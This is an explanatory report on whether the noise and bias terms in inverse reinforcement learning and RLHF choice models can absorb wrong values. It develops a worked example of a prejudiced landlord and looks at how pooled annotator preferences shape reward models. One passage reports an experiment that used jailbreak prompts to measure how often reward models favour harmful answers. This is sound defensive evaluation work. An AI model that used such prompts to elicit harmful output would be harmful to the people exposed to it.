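# Whether the noise and bias terms of human choice models can absorb moral error

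## What are the noise and bias terms, and what is moral error?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of machine-learning methods that infer a person's values by finding the ones that best explain their choices, such as a driver's turns or a shopper's purchases. People don't always act on their values, so these methods use models of choice that allow for lapses. The simplest models add a noise term, under which a person occasionally picks the worse option for no particular reason. A bias model describes regular departures from what the person values, such as impatience or short-sightedness. Researchers introduced both to account for people who fall short of their own values. Whether either can also account for people who act competently on the wrong values is a separate question.

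### Rewards and policies

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function, which assigns a number to how much each outcome or action is worth. For chess, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) gives the obvious rewards of 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. A program can then learn which moves lead to wins by playing itself many thousands of times. Most everyday activities have no such obvious reward function. *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng) uses the example of driving, where a driver balances several aims at once and it is hard to specify exactly how to trade them off. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) therefore works backwards from behaviour to rewards. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) originally posed the problem as extracting a reward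 function from observed, optimal behaviour.

A commuter's reward function might deduct one point for each minute on the road and five for a steep hill, and add three for a view of the lake. A policy specifies what an agent does in each situation, or how likely the agent is to do it. For example, this commuter always takes the lake road on dry days, and takes the ring road nine times in ten on wet days. An observer can see the policy after watching enough trips, but has to infer the reward. Google Maps has inferred travellers' rewards on a large scale. Rawat and Rust describe a model with 360 million parameters, fitted to 110 million trips, which recovered how travellers trade traffic and distance against hills, safety and scenery. It improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent.

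For some purposes, an engineer could also skip the reward and train a system to reproduce the policy directly, which researchers call imitation learning. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, point out that when the aim is imitation, an inferred reward function need not match the person's real preferences so long as it helps the system to imitate. It does need to match them when the aim is to find out what the person wants.

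### Why the models need an account of mistakes

Suppose the commuter misses a turning one morning in ten. A model that reproduces the missed turnings will forecast the commuter's mornings better than one that leaves them out, but it will give worse directions. In an essay on learning human values, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that a perfectly accurate model of a person yields only a copy of that person, so greater accuracy does not always make a model better, although modellers usually assume it does. To do better than the person, a system needs some account of which parts of the behaviour are mistakes. That account determines what the system should drop and what it should keep, so Christiano called the error model "the main affair" of IRL rather than an afterthought.

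Christiano also thought the account would be hard to supply. Even given unlimited computing power and a complete table of what someone would do after any possible sequence of observations, he regarded the problem of working out what the person wants as wide open. More data improves predictions of the person's behaviour, but those predictions already include the person's mistakes.

### The noise term

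The first IRL algorithms assumed that demonstrators made no mistakes. According to Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, the field soon moved to "noisily rational" demonstrators, and several groups arrived at the same formula in different ways. That formula is the Boltzmann model, in which the probability of choosing an option is proportional to exp(β × its value). Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, calls it the default model of stochastic choice in reinforcement learning. It also underlies the usual way of training language models on human feedback, where people choose the better of two answers.

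With two options, a and b, the model reduces to a single line. Write ΔR for the reward of a minus the reward of b. Then

P(a) = 1 / (1 + exp(−βΔR)).

The rationality coefficient, β, measures how closely a person's choices follow the reward. Its inverse, 1/β, is the temperature, so a higher temperature means more random choices. At β = 0, the person chooses between the two options with equal probability. As β grows without limit, the probability of choosing the better option approaches 1.

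If the lake road is worth 1 unit more to the commuter than the ring road and β is 1, the formula predicts that the commuter will take the lake road on about 73 mornings in 100. Doubling β to 2 raises this to about 88. Keeping β at 1 and making the lake road worth 2 units more has the same effect, because β and ΔR enter the formula only as a product. An observer who sees only the choices therefore cannot tell a careful commuter with a mild preference from a careless one with a strong preference, and estimating β requires first fixing the unit of reward.

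The formula also predicts fewer mistakes when the options differ more in value. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026), a paper on combining the preferences of many people, grants that the model misses much of human decision-making but defends it because people do err more often when two options are close in value and hard to compare. It is easy to believe that a commuter takes a slightly slower road on many mornings, but hard to believe that carelessness alone would lead one to often take a road that is an hour slower.

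Economists use the same formula but interpret it differently. In their models, as Rawat and Rust explain, each person always chooses the best option, and the choices look random only because the observer cannot see all the reasons. For example, the observer may not know that the commuter took the ring road on Tuesday to post a letter. Under this interpretation, the noise term contains no mistakes. Other work treats the noise as error. For example, *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) describes Boltzmann rationality as a model of the inability to optimise one's true reward. The second interpretation is the one that matters here, because the noise term gives a system a reason to depart from what the person did only if it represents error.

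### The planner and its biases

Many departures from a person's values are too regular to count as noise. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, introduced a general way of writing them down. They split a person into a reward function R and a planner p, the function that turns a reward function into behaviour. The planner holds all of the person's rationality and all of the person's biases, and the policy π is what comes out when the planner is applied to the reward:

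p(R) = π.

The Boltzmann model is one planner among many. So is perfect optimisation, and so is a habit of looking only one step ahead.

Skalse and Abate give the example of a person deciding whether to buy a gym membership. Buying it has a reward of −1, exercising has a reward of −16, and the resulting health benefits have a reward of 30. The person discounts the future hyperbolically, so a reward t steps away counts for 1/(1 + t) of its full value. At home, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, which is more than the 0 for doing nothing, so the person buys the membership. At the gym, the exercise counts in full and the benefits count for half, so exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, and the person goes home. The rewards were the same throughout, so the reversal came entirely from the planner. An observer who didn't know about this kind of discounting might conclude that the person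 enjoys paying for gyms and cares little about health.

Current models represent planning in more detail. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) replaced the usual assumption of unlimited foresight with a planner whose horizon is short and changes with the situation. They fitted it to 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 people overtaking on a simulated highway. The new planner raised the share of actions predicted correctly in held-out episodes from 55 to 65 per cent in the first task and from 63 to 72 per cent in the second. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) applies the same approach to language models, jointly fitting discounting, limited planning, a Boltzmann term, a tendency to repeat the last action, and occasional lapses in which choices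 do not depend on value.

But better prediction does not show that such a planner has correctly identified the mistakes. Kim and colleagues note that many different pairs of reward and planner can produce the same behaviour, so anyone inferring the reward must assume something about how the person plans. Armstrong and Mindermann call such an assumption normative when observation cannot supply it. For example, someone has to decide whether turning back at the gym door is a failure to pursue health or a sign that the person prefers the sofa.

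### Execution error and moral error

All of these devices describe what this report's terms call execution error: failing to act on the values one has.

The gym-goer who values health but fails to achieve it and the commuter who knows the way but drives past the turning both make execution errors. Moral error is having wrong values. Someone who makes no execution errors can still be in moral error, because skill in getting what they want has no bearing on whether they should want it.

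Aristotle drew this distinction in Book 7 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*. A person who lacks self-control deliberates well but acts against the result, while a vicious person acts on a deliberate choice that is bad. He compares the first to a city that has good laws but doesn't use them, and the second to "a city that uses its laws, but has wicked laws to use". Suppose two people fail to visit a sick friend. The one who lacks self-control had resolved to go, but stayed on the sofa and is sorry the next day. The vicious one thinks a sick friend is not worth an afternoon and spends the time as planned.

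Aristotle adds several differences between weakness of will and vice. Weakness of will comes and goes, like epilepsy, whereas vice is continuous, like a wasting disease. The weak-willed person is prone to regret and the vicious person is not, because vicious people are unaware of their vice. But the two lead to similar actions, and the friend goes unvisited either way. This is a problem for IRL, because its usual data list situations and choices but not regret. Frequency is a poor substitute, because a bias can be as constant as a conviction. The gym-goer, for example, may turn back at the door every time.

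Aristotle's vicious person is an extreme case of moral error. A person can also be fair in nearly everything but hold one bad value that affects one kind of decision. Some bad decisions are neither sort of error. Someone who skips the visit because of a false report that the friend has recovered has good values and a sound plan but is mistaken about a fact.

### What a system could be trying to learn

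Whether a bad value counts as an error for a learning system depends on what the system is supposed to learn. A descriptive target is a learning target defined by facts about what people value, now or after reflection. A system with this kind of target succeeds when its reward function matches those values.

A normative target is a learning target defined by what is right or good, which may differ from what people value. A system with such a target could match everyone's values exactly and still miss that target.

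Anyone who talks about a normative target assumes that values can be mistaken. People ordinarily assume this too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005) observes that we think we can discover that our own sincere moral disapproval was misguided. Philosophers disagree about what, if anything, would make such disapproval misguided. Moral realists hold that moral claims purport to report facts and that some of them are true. Error theorists agree that moral claims purport to report facts but hold that none are true. Non-cognitivists deny that moral claims purport to report facts. We can construct an example without settling this dispute by stipulating one moral fact and examining how a model would treat it.

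### The landlord

A landlord has a flat to let and must choose between two applicants, one of whom has the better record as a tenant. We assume throughout that where an applicant comes from is morally irrelevant and that the better record is worth 1 unit. By the right values, the applicant with the better record is ahead by 1 unit, whether that applicant is local or foreign.

When both applicants are local, the landlord picks the one with the better record 95 times in 100. But when a foreigner has a better record than a local, the landlord picks the local 90 times in 100.

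The five lapses among the local pairs look like ordinary noise. They also show that the landlord can tell a good record from a poor one and usually acts on the difference. The 90 choices against the foreigner have more than one possible explanation. Perhaps the landlord means to go by the record alone, but unease at an unfamiliar name sways the choice. That would be execution error, and a system choosing tenants for the landlord should correct it by following the records. Or perhaps the landlord wants local tenants and chooses them deliberately. The landlord would then be acting on a wrong value fairly successfully, and a system that learned this value and pursued it without noise would turn the foreigner away every time.

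Designers of error models already have to take a position on such cases. In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) assume that people have true preferences which cognitive bias can hide. They lower β for each comparison that a language model judges likely to be biased, so that it counts less in training. One of their two datasets covered 30 biases, and they left out its examples of stereotyping, reasoning that these reflect social rather than cognitive bias. That boundary is reasonable for a study of faulty reasoning, but drawing it required a decision about what sort of failing stereotyping is, which the researchers could not have inferred from the choices.

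A model fitted to the landlord's choices can attribute the 90 to the noise term, a bias in the planner, or the reward function itself. If the landlord simply prefers locals, can noise or planner bias account for the 90, leaving a reward function in which only the record counts?

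## Can the Boltzmann temperature stand for wrong values?

If the reward function depends only on the record, noise cannot account for the landlord's 90 choices. Under the Boltzmann model, a person may often choose the worse of two options, but never more often than the better one, and the landlord chooses the worse one nine times in ten.

### Why the best option is always the likeliest

The two-option formula is a special case of a general one, which also covers problems where one choice leads on to another:

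P(a|s) = exp(βQ\*(s, a)) / Σ exp(βQ\*(s, a′)).

Here s is the situation, a is an action, and the sum runs over every action a′ open to the person in s. Q\*(s, a) is the total reward the person can expect from taking a now and acting perfectly afterwards, usually with later rewards discounted. Since the sum is the same for every action, P(a|s) is proportional to exp(βQ\*(s, a)). Skalse and Abate cite Ramachandran and Amir (2007) as an example of the model's use.

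Dividing the probability of one action by that of another cancels the sum:

P(a|s) / P(b|s) = exp(β[Q\*(s, a) − Q\*(s, b)]).

When β is positive, this ratio is above 1 exactly when a is worth more than b. So a more valuable action is always more likely than a less valuable one, and the best action is the most likely. Lowering β toward 0 brings the ratio closer to 1 but never past it.

In a choice between two options, then, noise can account for a moral error that a person makes less than half the time. Suppose a milder landlord passes over a better-qualified foreigner 30 times in 100. The fair reward fits those choices with β = ln(70/30) = 0.85. The model treats the 30 errors as noise whether they come from carelessness or from a prejudice the landlord acts on only some days, and a system that maximised the fair reward would not repeat them.

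With more than two options, a person can be wrong most of the time and still fit the model. Suppose ten people apply for the flat, one has a record 1 unit better than the rest, and β is 1. The best applicant gets the flat only 23 times in 100. But each of the other nine gets it between 8 and 9 times in 100, so the mistakes have to be spread across all nine, and the model could not fit a landlord who kept choosing the same wrong applicant.

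Some researchers use a version in which people allow for their own future mistakes. In *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Cundy and Filan (2018) compute the value of an action assuming that the person will keep choosing noisily. The most likely action is then the best one for someone who expects to make mistakes later, which may be cautious. For a single decision such as the landlord's, the two versions are the same.

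Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that a learner who assumes Boltzmann choice and has unlimited data is certain to find a reward function with the right optimal policies if, and only if, the person's real behaviour meets two conditions. Every action must have some chance of occurring, and the best actions must have the highest chance. Boltzmann choice meets both conditions at any positive β. The formula can therefore be wrong in many ways without misleading the learner about which actions are best. For instance, people might make serious mistakes as often as minor ones. But if we take the fair reward as the true one, the landlord's behaviour does not meet these conditions, and the learner ends up with a reward function that favours turning the foreigner away.

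### Fitting the landlord's choices

Under the fair reward, the better record is worth 1 unit whoever has it. In the mixed cases, where a foreigner has a better record than a local, the landlord picks the better applicant 10 times in 100. To match that with the fair reward held fixed, β would have to be ln(10/90) = −2.20. No amount of noise corresponds to a negative β, because choices are already completely random at β = 0.

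The best non-negative value is therefore β = 0, which is equivalent to tossing a coin. The log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that a model assigns to the choices actually made, measures how well the model fits. Values closer to zero mean a better fit. Coin-tossing scores −69.3 per 100 mixed cases. A model that gives the local a 90 per cent chance scores −32.5, which makes the observed choices about 10^16 times more probable.

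Pairs of local applicants need a very different value. The landlord picks the better record in 95 of 100 such pairs, so β = ln(95/5) = 2.94. A single β fitted to 100 pairs of each kind must match 105 choices of the better record out of 200, which gives a value of about 0.10. It predicts that the landlord will pick the better record 52.5 per cent of the time in both kinds of pair. This is wrong for the local pairs as well as the mixed ones, since it describes a landlord who can hardly tell a good record from a bad one.

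If the learner can also adjust the reward, it can keep β at 2.94 and add a penalty of 1.75 for being foreign. A foreigner with the better record then scores 0.75 units below the local, and 2.94 × −0.75 gives the −2.20 needed to fit the choices.

| Model | Better record chosen, two locals | Better record chosen, foreigner ahead | Log-likelihood, 200 choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair reward, β = 2.94 | 95% | 95% | −290.0 |
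| Fair reward, β = 0.10 | 52.5% | 52.5% | −138.4 |
| Penalty of 1.75 for being foreign, β = 2.94 | 95% | 10% | −52.4 |

The last model fits both kinds of case exactly, so a learner free to choose the reward will choose this model. It treats the prejudice as something the landlord values. The noise term then covers the five lapses among the local pairs and the ten mixed cases in which the foreigner got the flat, so a system using this model would count those ten fair decisions as mistakes.

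A designer might try to prevent this by making the learner give little weight to the landlord's choices. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that most current Bayesian IRL methods require the designer to choose β. In that paper's simulated grid worlds, a learner with little data did better when it assumed a less reliable expert than the real one, and slightly underestimating β seemed safer than overestimating it. So the designer could set β very low and give the learner a strong prior favouring the fair reward.

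This works for a while. At β = 0.01, 100 mixed cases favour the prejudiced reward over the fair one by only 2 to 1, which a strong presumption easily outweighs. After 1,000 cases the odds are about 1,100 to 1. A low β slows the learner's response to the landlord's prejudice, but the evidence still favours the prejudiced reward. It also slows learning from the landlord's good decisions by the same amount.

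### Weak concern or clumsy execution

Even where the noise term can cover a moral error, we cannot tell from the choices whether there was one. In the commuter's case, doubling β had the same effect as doubling the difference in reward. In longer problems too, multiplying every reward by a positive number c multiplies every Q\* by c, and dividing β by c then restores the original probabilities, so only the product βR is identifiable.

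*Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Nonparametric Spatio-Temporal Subgoal Modeling* (2018) notes that scaling up the assumed reward makes the expert look more skilled, so anyone who rescales the reward has to readjust β. The paper therefore looks for a model of rationality that doesn't depend on the reward's scale.

Once somebody supplies β, the choices determine much more about the reward function. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves that a Boltzmann policy with a known β fixes the reward function up to two kinds of change. The first, potential shaping, adds an amount for entering a state and subtracts it, allowing for discounting, on leaving. The second moves reward between the possible results of an action while keeping the average the same. Neither changes the ordering of policies. Skalse and Abate showed that a learner with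 the wrong β still orders policies correctly, and that this is the only error in the Boltzmann model for which that is true.

For many engineering purposes only the ordering of options matters, but someone can rank two options correctly and still make a moral error about how much better one is. Suppose a landlord can afford either to mend a dangerous stair or to repaint a front door, and chooses the stair 60 times in 100. The product βΔR is then ln(60/40) = 0.41. Perhaps the landlord makes a moral error, carrying out decisions as reliably as the first landlord judges local applicants (β = 2.94) but valuing the tenants' safety only 0.14 units more than the paint. Or perhaps the landlord makes an execution error, valuing safety a full unit more but often sending the builder the wrong instructions (β = 0.41). Both errors produce the same choice probabilities.

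Measuring the landlord's reliability elsewhere, such as in paying bills, could help settle the matter only if the landlord is equally reliable here, which is doubtful. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, survey models that give each person who rates a language model's answers a separate β, and note that a single β per rater can be too restrictive because someone may be very reliable on some kinds of question and much less so on others. A landlord could likewise be careful about money and careless about repairs. Carelessness about repairs might also be a way of not caring enough about tenants, which makes it even harder to tell which of the two numbers should change.

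For the original landlord, though, dividing the log-odds by β gives a reward difference of −2.20/β in the mixed cases. Changing β changes how strong the preference for locals appears, but the difference is negative for every positive β, so the confound cannot remove the preference.

### Negative and varying coefficients

The algebra allows β to be negative. In Liu and colleagues' formula for individual raters, β can be any real number, and a negative value would describe a rater who tends to pick the worse answer. Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, describe an actor whose β goes to minus infinity as perfectly "anti-rational", always selecting the worst outcome.

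With β at −2.20, the fair reward reproduces the landlord's choices in the mixed cases. But someone choosing at β = −2.20 is no more random than someone choosing at β = 2.20; they just favor the options with lower reward. A negative β therefore describes systematic error, which makes it a simple bias model.

Picking the worse applicant nine times in ten is also the wrong rule for this landlord. If the local has the better record, that rule would usually give the flat to the foreigner. But this landlord prefers locals, and the fitted penalty implies that the local would get the flat in all but about 1 case in 3,000. To fit that as well, the fair reward needs β = 8.09 when the local has the better record, −2.20 when the foreigner does, and 2.94 when both applicants are local.

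So β would have to depend on the situation. Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, replaces the constant β with a function β(s). Such a model could help a robot working alongside people predict where they are likely to make mistakes. A driver, for example, may handle a motorway well and a roundabout badly.

For the landlord, β(s) has to depend on where the applicants come from and which of them has the better record. It then fully describes the prejudice and no longer measures randomness. Even then, it cannot reproduce a preference between equally good applicants. If a local and a foreigner have equal records, the fair reward difference is zero, so the model predicts an even split for any β. The penalty of 1.75 instead predicts that the local will get the flat more than 99 times in 100. To fit that preference, the designer must add something to the model besides a coefficient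 on the fair reward.

Lerner's equations also show why it is hard to tell which part of such a model is the reward. They use one list of weights for the reward and another for the reliability, and apply both to the same features of the situation. Swapping the two lists leaves every probability unchanged. Lerner accepts that, with only one person's behaviour to go on, the two sets of parameters are redundant and neither can be identified as the reward.

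To break the tie, Lerner assumes that several people share one reward function and differ only in where they are reliable. This is reasonable in an experiment where everyone has received the same clear instructions, but applied to moral values, it would assume the answer to the question at issue. If all the landlords in a town preferred locals, the method would assign that preference to the shared reward.

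A regular execution error causes the same difficulty even when it has nothing to do with morality. Cundy and Filan give the example of a person who crosses a city by taxi without ever considering a friend's bicycle, which would be faster. An algorithm that doesn't account for this habit might infer that the person likes sitting in taxis. Similarly, if the landlord merely flinches at unfamiliar names, and the flinch determines nine cases in ten, a Boltzmann learner will record it as a value.

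Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, observe that most IRL algorithms rely on some form of noisy optimality, even though human data differ visibly from data simulated under that assumption. Researchers have responded with more detailed models of bias, but the pairs of planner and reward in these models raise their own problems.

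### What the randomness represents

All of this treats the noise as error, but people have derived the formula from quite different ideas about why choices vary.

One derivation comes from the psychologist R. Duncan Luce, who began in 1959 with the axiom that adding options should not change the relative odds of choosing the existing ones (McFadden 1976, *Quantal Choice Analysis*). If the landlord is twice as likely to choose Ann as Ben, that should remain true when Carl applies. The Boltzmann form follows from this axiom, given a suitable scale of value. *The Scientific Contributions of James Heckman and Daniel McFadden* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2000) describes choice, on the psychologists' view, as "intrinsically probabilistic". IRL researchers usually go further and treat the less likely choices as slips. This requires an additional premise, because Luce's axiom concerns only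 how often people choose things, not whether the rarer choice was a mistake.

Ortega and Braun derive the formula from the cost of thinking. An antelope that compared every possible escape route before running would be eaten first, so it does better to settle for a decent route quickly. In their theory, a chooser starts with habitual probabilities p₀ and moves away from them towards better options, at a price. The chooser's final probabilities p maximise

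Σ p(x)U(x) − (1/β) Σ p(x) log[p(x)/p₀(x)],

where U(x) is the gain from option x. The first term is the expected gain, and the second is the cost of departing from habit, at a price of 1/β per unit. The solution is

p(x) ∝ p₀(x) exp(βU(x)).

If the chooser has no habits and starts out indifferent, p₀ is the same for every option and the model reduces to the ordinary Boltzmann model. A high temperature then means that thinking takes a lot of effort. Picking a worse option is not quite a mistake on this account, because finding a better one would have taken more effort than it was worth.

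When the habits are uneven, however, the best option may not be the most likely to be chosen. The fair reward can then also fit the landlord's choices, with the prejudice placed in the habit. Suppose β stays at 2.94 and the landlord, before looking at the records, favours a local over a foreigner by 171 to 1. Reading the records multiplies the foreigner's odds by 19, which brings them to the observed 1 to 9.

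But the factor of 171 accounts for this, not the temperature. That factor is equivalent to the penalty of 1.75, since exp(2.94 × 1.75) is about 171. At a fixed β, no set of choices could show whether the landlord favours locals out of habit or values having them.

The two accounts do predict different choices if the landlord has more time to think. Suppose the extra time raised β to 8. If the preference for locals is only a habit, the better-qualified foreigner would now get the flat about 95 times in 100. If it is a value, more thought would help the landlord act on it, and the foreigner would get the flat about once in 400. This test assumes that extra time changes only β, but a landlord might also use the time to think up reasons for preferring locals.

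McFadden's 1974 model gives mathematical form to the economists' reading, on which choices look random only because of what the observer can't see. In the model, a person's utility from an option is the sum of v, which is common to everyone with the same observed characteristics, and e, which reflects the individual's own tastes. The analyst can't see e and so treats it as a random draw. If the draws are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a long right tail, the choice probabilities take the Boltzmann form. The coefficient β is then inversely proportional to the spread of e, so a low β means that unseen tastes matter a great deal.

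On this reading the noise term contains values, including any bad ones that the analyst has left out of the model. Suppose the landlord's file lists each applicant's record but not where the applicant comes from. The analyst sees 200 choices, of which 105 went to the applicant with the better record, and β = 0.10 now fits as well as any model based on records alone could. The standard deviation of the unseen tastes is almost 13 times the value of a better record. The temperature has absorbed the prejudice, so the recovered reward function contains only the record, and a system that maximised it would treat foreigners fairly.

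But it did so by luck. If a foreigner had had the better record in more than about 53 per cent of the cases, applicants with better records would have lost more often than they won, and the analyst would have concluded that the landlord prefers bad tenants. Even when the mixture of cases is favourable, the noise term includes both the prejudice and reasons that the analyst would want to keep, such as the landlord's knowledge that one applicant's mother lives next door and needs looking after, with nothing to mark the prejudice as wrong.

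A prejudice also violates the assumption that the unseen tastes are independent. McFadden illustrates the problem with a choice between a pony and a bicycle. If people choose each half the time, adding a second bicycle in another colour should leave the pony with about half the choices and split the rest between the bicycles. The Boltzmann formula gives each of the three a third, because it does not account for someone who dislikes one bicycle probably disliking the other. Similarly, a dislike of foreigners counts against every foreign applicant.

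We cannot tell from choices alone which account of the randomness is right. McFadden notes that a person who draws new tastes before each decision, and then acts on them perfectly, is formally equivalent to a series of different people whose tastes never change. The landlord's 90 choices for the local and 10 for the foreigner could come equally well from one person who wavers or from 100 landlords deciding once each, 90 of whom would always choose the local and 10 the foreigner.

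## What does the noise term absorb when many people's choices are pooled?

When the choices come from many people, the noise term absorbs the values of whoever is outvoted, whether those values are good or bad. This matters most for language models, because developers train them on comparisons from large groups of people and usually fit a single reward function to all the comparisons.

### One reward function for everyone

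The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people called annotators pick the better of two answers to the same prompt. Developers then train a reward model, often a language model whose final layer they have replaced with one that outputs a single score. As Liu and colleagues explain, training chooses the scores r that maximise the average of

log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

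where x is the prompt, y₁ is the answer the annotator picked, y₂ is the other answer, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). This is the logarithm of the two-option formula with β fixed at 1. Developers then train the language model to give answers that score highly.

The formula has no variable for who made each choice. *PEBS* (2026), a paper on correcting for differences between raters, notes that the result fits an average rater who matches no actual annotator. *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) observes that three RLHF papers from 2020 to 2022 assumed a single human teacher, although the people involved disagreed 23 to 37 per cent of the time. In such a model, only the noise term allows two people to answer the same question differently, so it absorbs all disagreement between them.

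### A town of landlords

Suppose 100 landlords each choose between a foreigner and a local, and the foreigner has the better record. Seventy landlords are fair and always go by the record, thirty are prejudiced and always choose the local, and none of them chooses by mistake.

A fair reward with β = 0.85 fits these choices exactly, as it did for the milder landlord who passed over foreigners 30 times in 100. The noise term has absorbed the moral error of 30 people, although none of them chose at random.

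In a second town the shares are reversed, so 70 landlords are prejudiced and 30 are fair. The fitted reward favours the local by 1 unit, β is again 0.85, and the 30 fair decisions are treated as noise. The log-likelihood is −61.1 in both towns, so goodness of fit does not indicate which reward is fair. β depends only on the size of the majority. It would be 2.20 if 90 landlords agreed and 0.04 if 51 did.

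Even in the town with a fair majority, the noise term absorbs the prejudice only where the majority has a preference. Suppose a foreigner and a local have equal records. The fair landlords toss a coin and the prejudiced ones pick the local, so the local gets the flat 65 times in 100, whereas a fair reward predicts 50. With β at 1, fitting both the tied and the mixed cases requires a reward of 1.47 for the better record and a penalty of 0.62 for being foreign. A system maximising that reward would still choose a foreigner with a better record, but it would choose the local in every tie, so the 30 prejudiced landlords would decide every case on which the other 70 are indifferent.

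Those numbers also imply that landlords choosing between two locals will pick the one with the better record 81 times in 100, when in fact they always do. More data would not remove this misfit. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) proved that a single model of this kind cannot represent a mixture of people who each follow a different one.

Training the language model on the reward can then widen the majority's lead. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes how strong optimisation concentrates a model's answers on the few with the highest reward. In the tied cases, a 65 per cent share for locals becomes 100 per cent.

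### Hidden context and Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives a general account of what pooling does. It defines hidden context as anything that affects people's choices but is not an input to the reward model. A person's utility is u(a, z), where a is the option and z is the hidden context. The learner's data show only how often a beats b on average over z. Both an annotator's identity and a random misjudgement count as hidden context, so the mathematics treats differences in values and random errors as the same sort of thing.

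Their main theorem says that pooled training ranks options by Borda count, a rule from the theory of voting. The Borda count of an option is the average probability that it beats the other options:

BC(a) = (1/n) Σ p(a, b),

where n is the number of options, p(a, b) is the share of choices that favour a over b, and the sum runs over every option b.

Sometimes this gives a sensible answer. The ranking matches the ranking by average utility if the hidden influences are independent and have the same, not too oddly shaped, distribution for every option. Random slips in judging each applicant could satisfy this condition, but a prejudice against foreigners violates it, as it violated the similar assumption in McFadden's model.

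Borda count also depends little on how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises school students on college admissions. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students in the United States. Suppose the information raises a low-income student's utility by 50 units and lowers a richer student's by 1. If 80 per cent of users are richer, including it raises average utility by 9.2 units but loses four comparisons out of five, so the trained chatbot leaves it out. The researchers proved that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from comparisons like these, even with unlimited data.

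Knowing the average would not reliably correct a moral error either. If the prejudiced majority had only a mild preference for locals and the fair minority cared strongly, the average would favour the foreigner. If the prejudiced landlords cared more, the average would favour the local even in the town where fair landlords outnumber them. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

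The pooled ranking can depend on which comparisons the developers collected. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, half the annotators value three answers at 6, 1 and 4, and the other half value them at 3, 9 and 4. The second answer has the highest average, and the third is neither group's favourite. Pooled training ranks the second answer above the first when the third makes up 2 per cent of the answers sampled for comparison, but reverses that order when the third makes up 4 per cent.

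Siththaranjan and colleagues tested their account on conversations in which annotators had judged half the comparisons by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. They trained reward models on each half and on both together, without labels in the combined data to show which standard applied. They then used jailbreak prompts, which are written to make a chatbot give a harmful answer, and counted how often each reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one. The helpfulness model did so for 52.4 per cent of prompts, the harmlessness model for 3.7 per cent and the combined model for 25.1 per cent. But the harmlessness model was no better than chance at picking the more helpful answer to ordinary prompts.

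The proposed remedy, distributional preference learning, gives each answer a range of scores instead of a single one. When the two halves were combined, the ranges were wider relative to the differences between answers, so the method detected the mixture of standards without being given any information about it. Scoring each answer by the bottom end of its range cut the jailbreak rate to 13.4 per cent, with little loss of accuracy in judging helpfulness.

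A wide range shows that people disagree but doesn't show who is right. In this experiment, caution worked because the strongest objections were to harmful answers. Among landlords, the same caution could give a veto to a minority who strongly dislike foreign applicants.

### A separate β for each annotator

The models that give each annotator a separate β record who made each choice. In Freedman and colleagues' version, β can be zero or any positive number, and all the annotators share one utility function. In one of their examples, three professors with β values of 0, 0.01 and 50 recommend papers. The first answers at random and the third is almost always right. The researchers leave differences in values as an open problem.

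*Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (2023) proves that a learner using such a model will converge on the true reward if it asks enough random questions and every teacher has a positive, finite β. The proof assumes that the teachers differ only in how reliably they follow the same reward. A landlord who always picks the local in mixed cases breaks that assumption. If the shared reward is fair, the best available β for this landlord is 0, so the model treats the landlord's consistent choices as random and ignores them. In the town with a prejudiced majority, it treats the fair landlords' choices the same way.

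A model with a negative β can learn from a dissenter's choices by reversing them. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that does this when training simulated robots. The method learns a single reward function, along with a trust value for each expert that plays the role of β. If an expert consistently prefers the behaviour with the lower reward, their trust value becomes negative and the method counts each of their answers as evidence for the opposite.

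This works well when the dissenter is mistaken. In simulations with three reliable experts and one who gave reversed answers, the method found the correct reward in all 200 runs, but with one reliable expert and three reversed ones, it never did. Changing the sign of the reward and of every trust value leaves all the choice probabilities the same, so no one can tell from the choices which side is reversed. The method starts with the same trust value for everyone, so it settles on the reward that fits the majority's choices.

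In the mixed cases from the town with a prejudiced majority, each fair landlord would get a negative β. Their choices in favour of foreigners would then count as further evidence for turning foreigners away. Hosseini and colleagues warn that where people legitimately hold different values, reversing a dissenter's choices could override a valid preference.

But most prejudiced landlords would still be right about some things. Those in this example judge local applicants perfectly well. When Hosseini and colleagues simulated an expert who gave reversed answers only a quarter or half of the time, the trust value ended up near zero or slightly positive. A landlord who is prejudiced only against foreigners might get a similar value. The learner would then give less weight to all of that landlord's choices, including the sound ones about locals.

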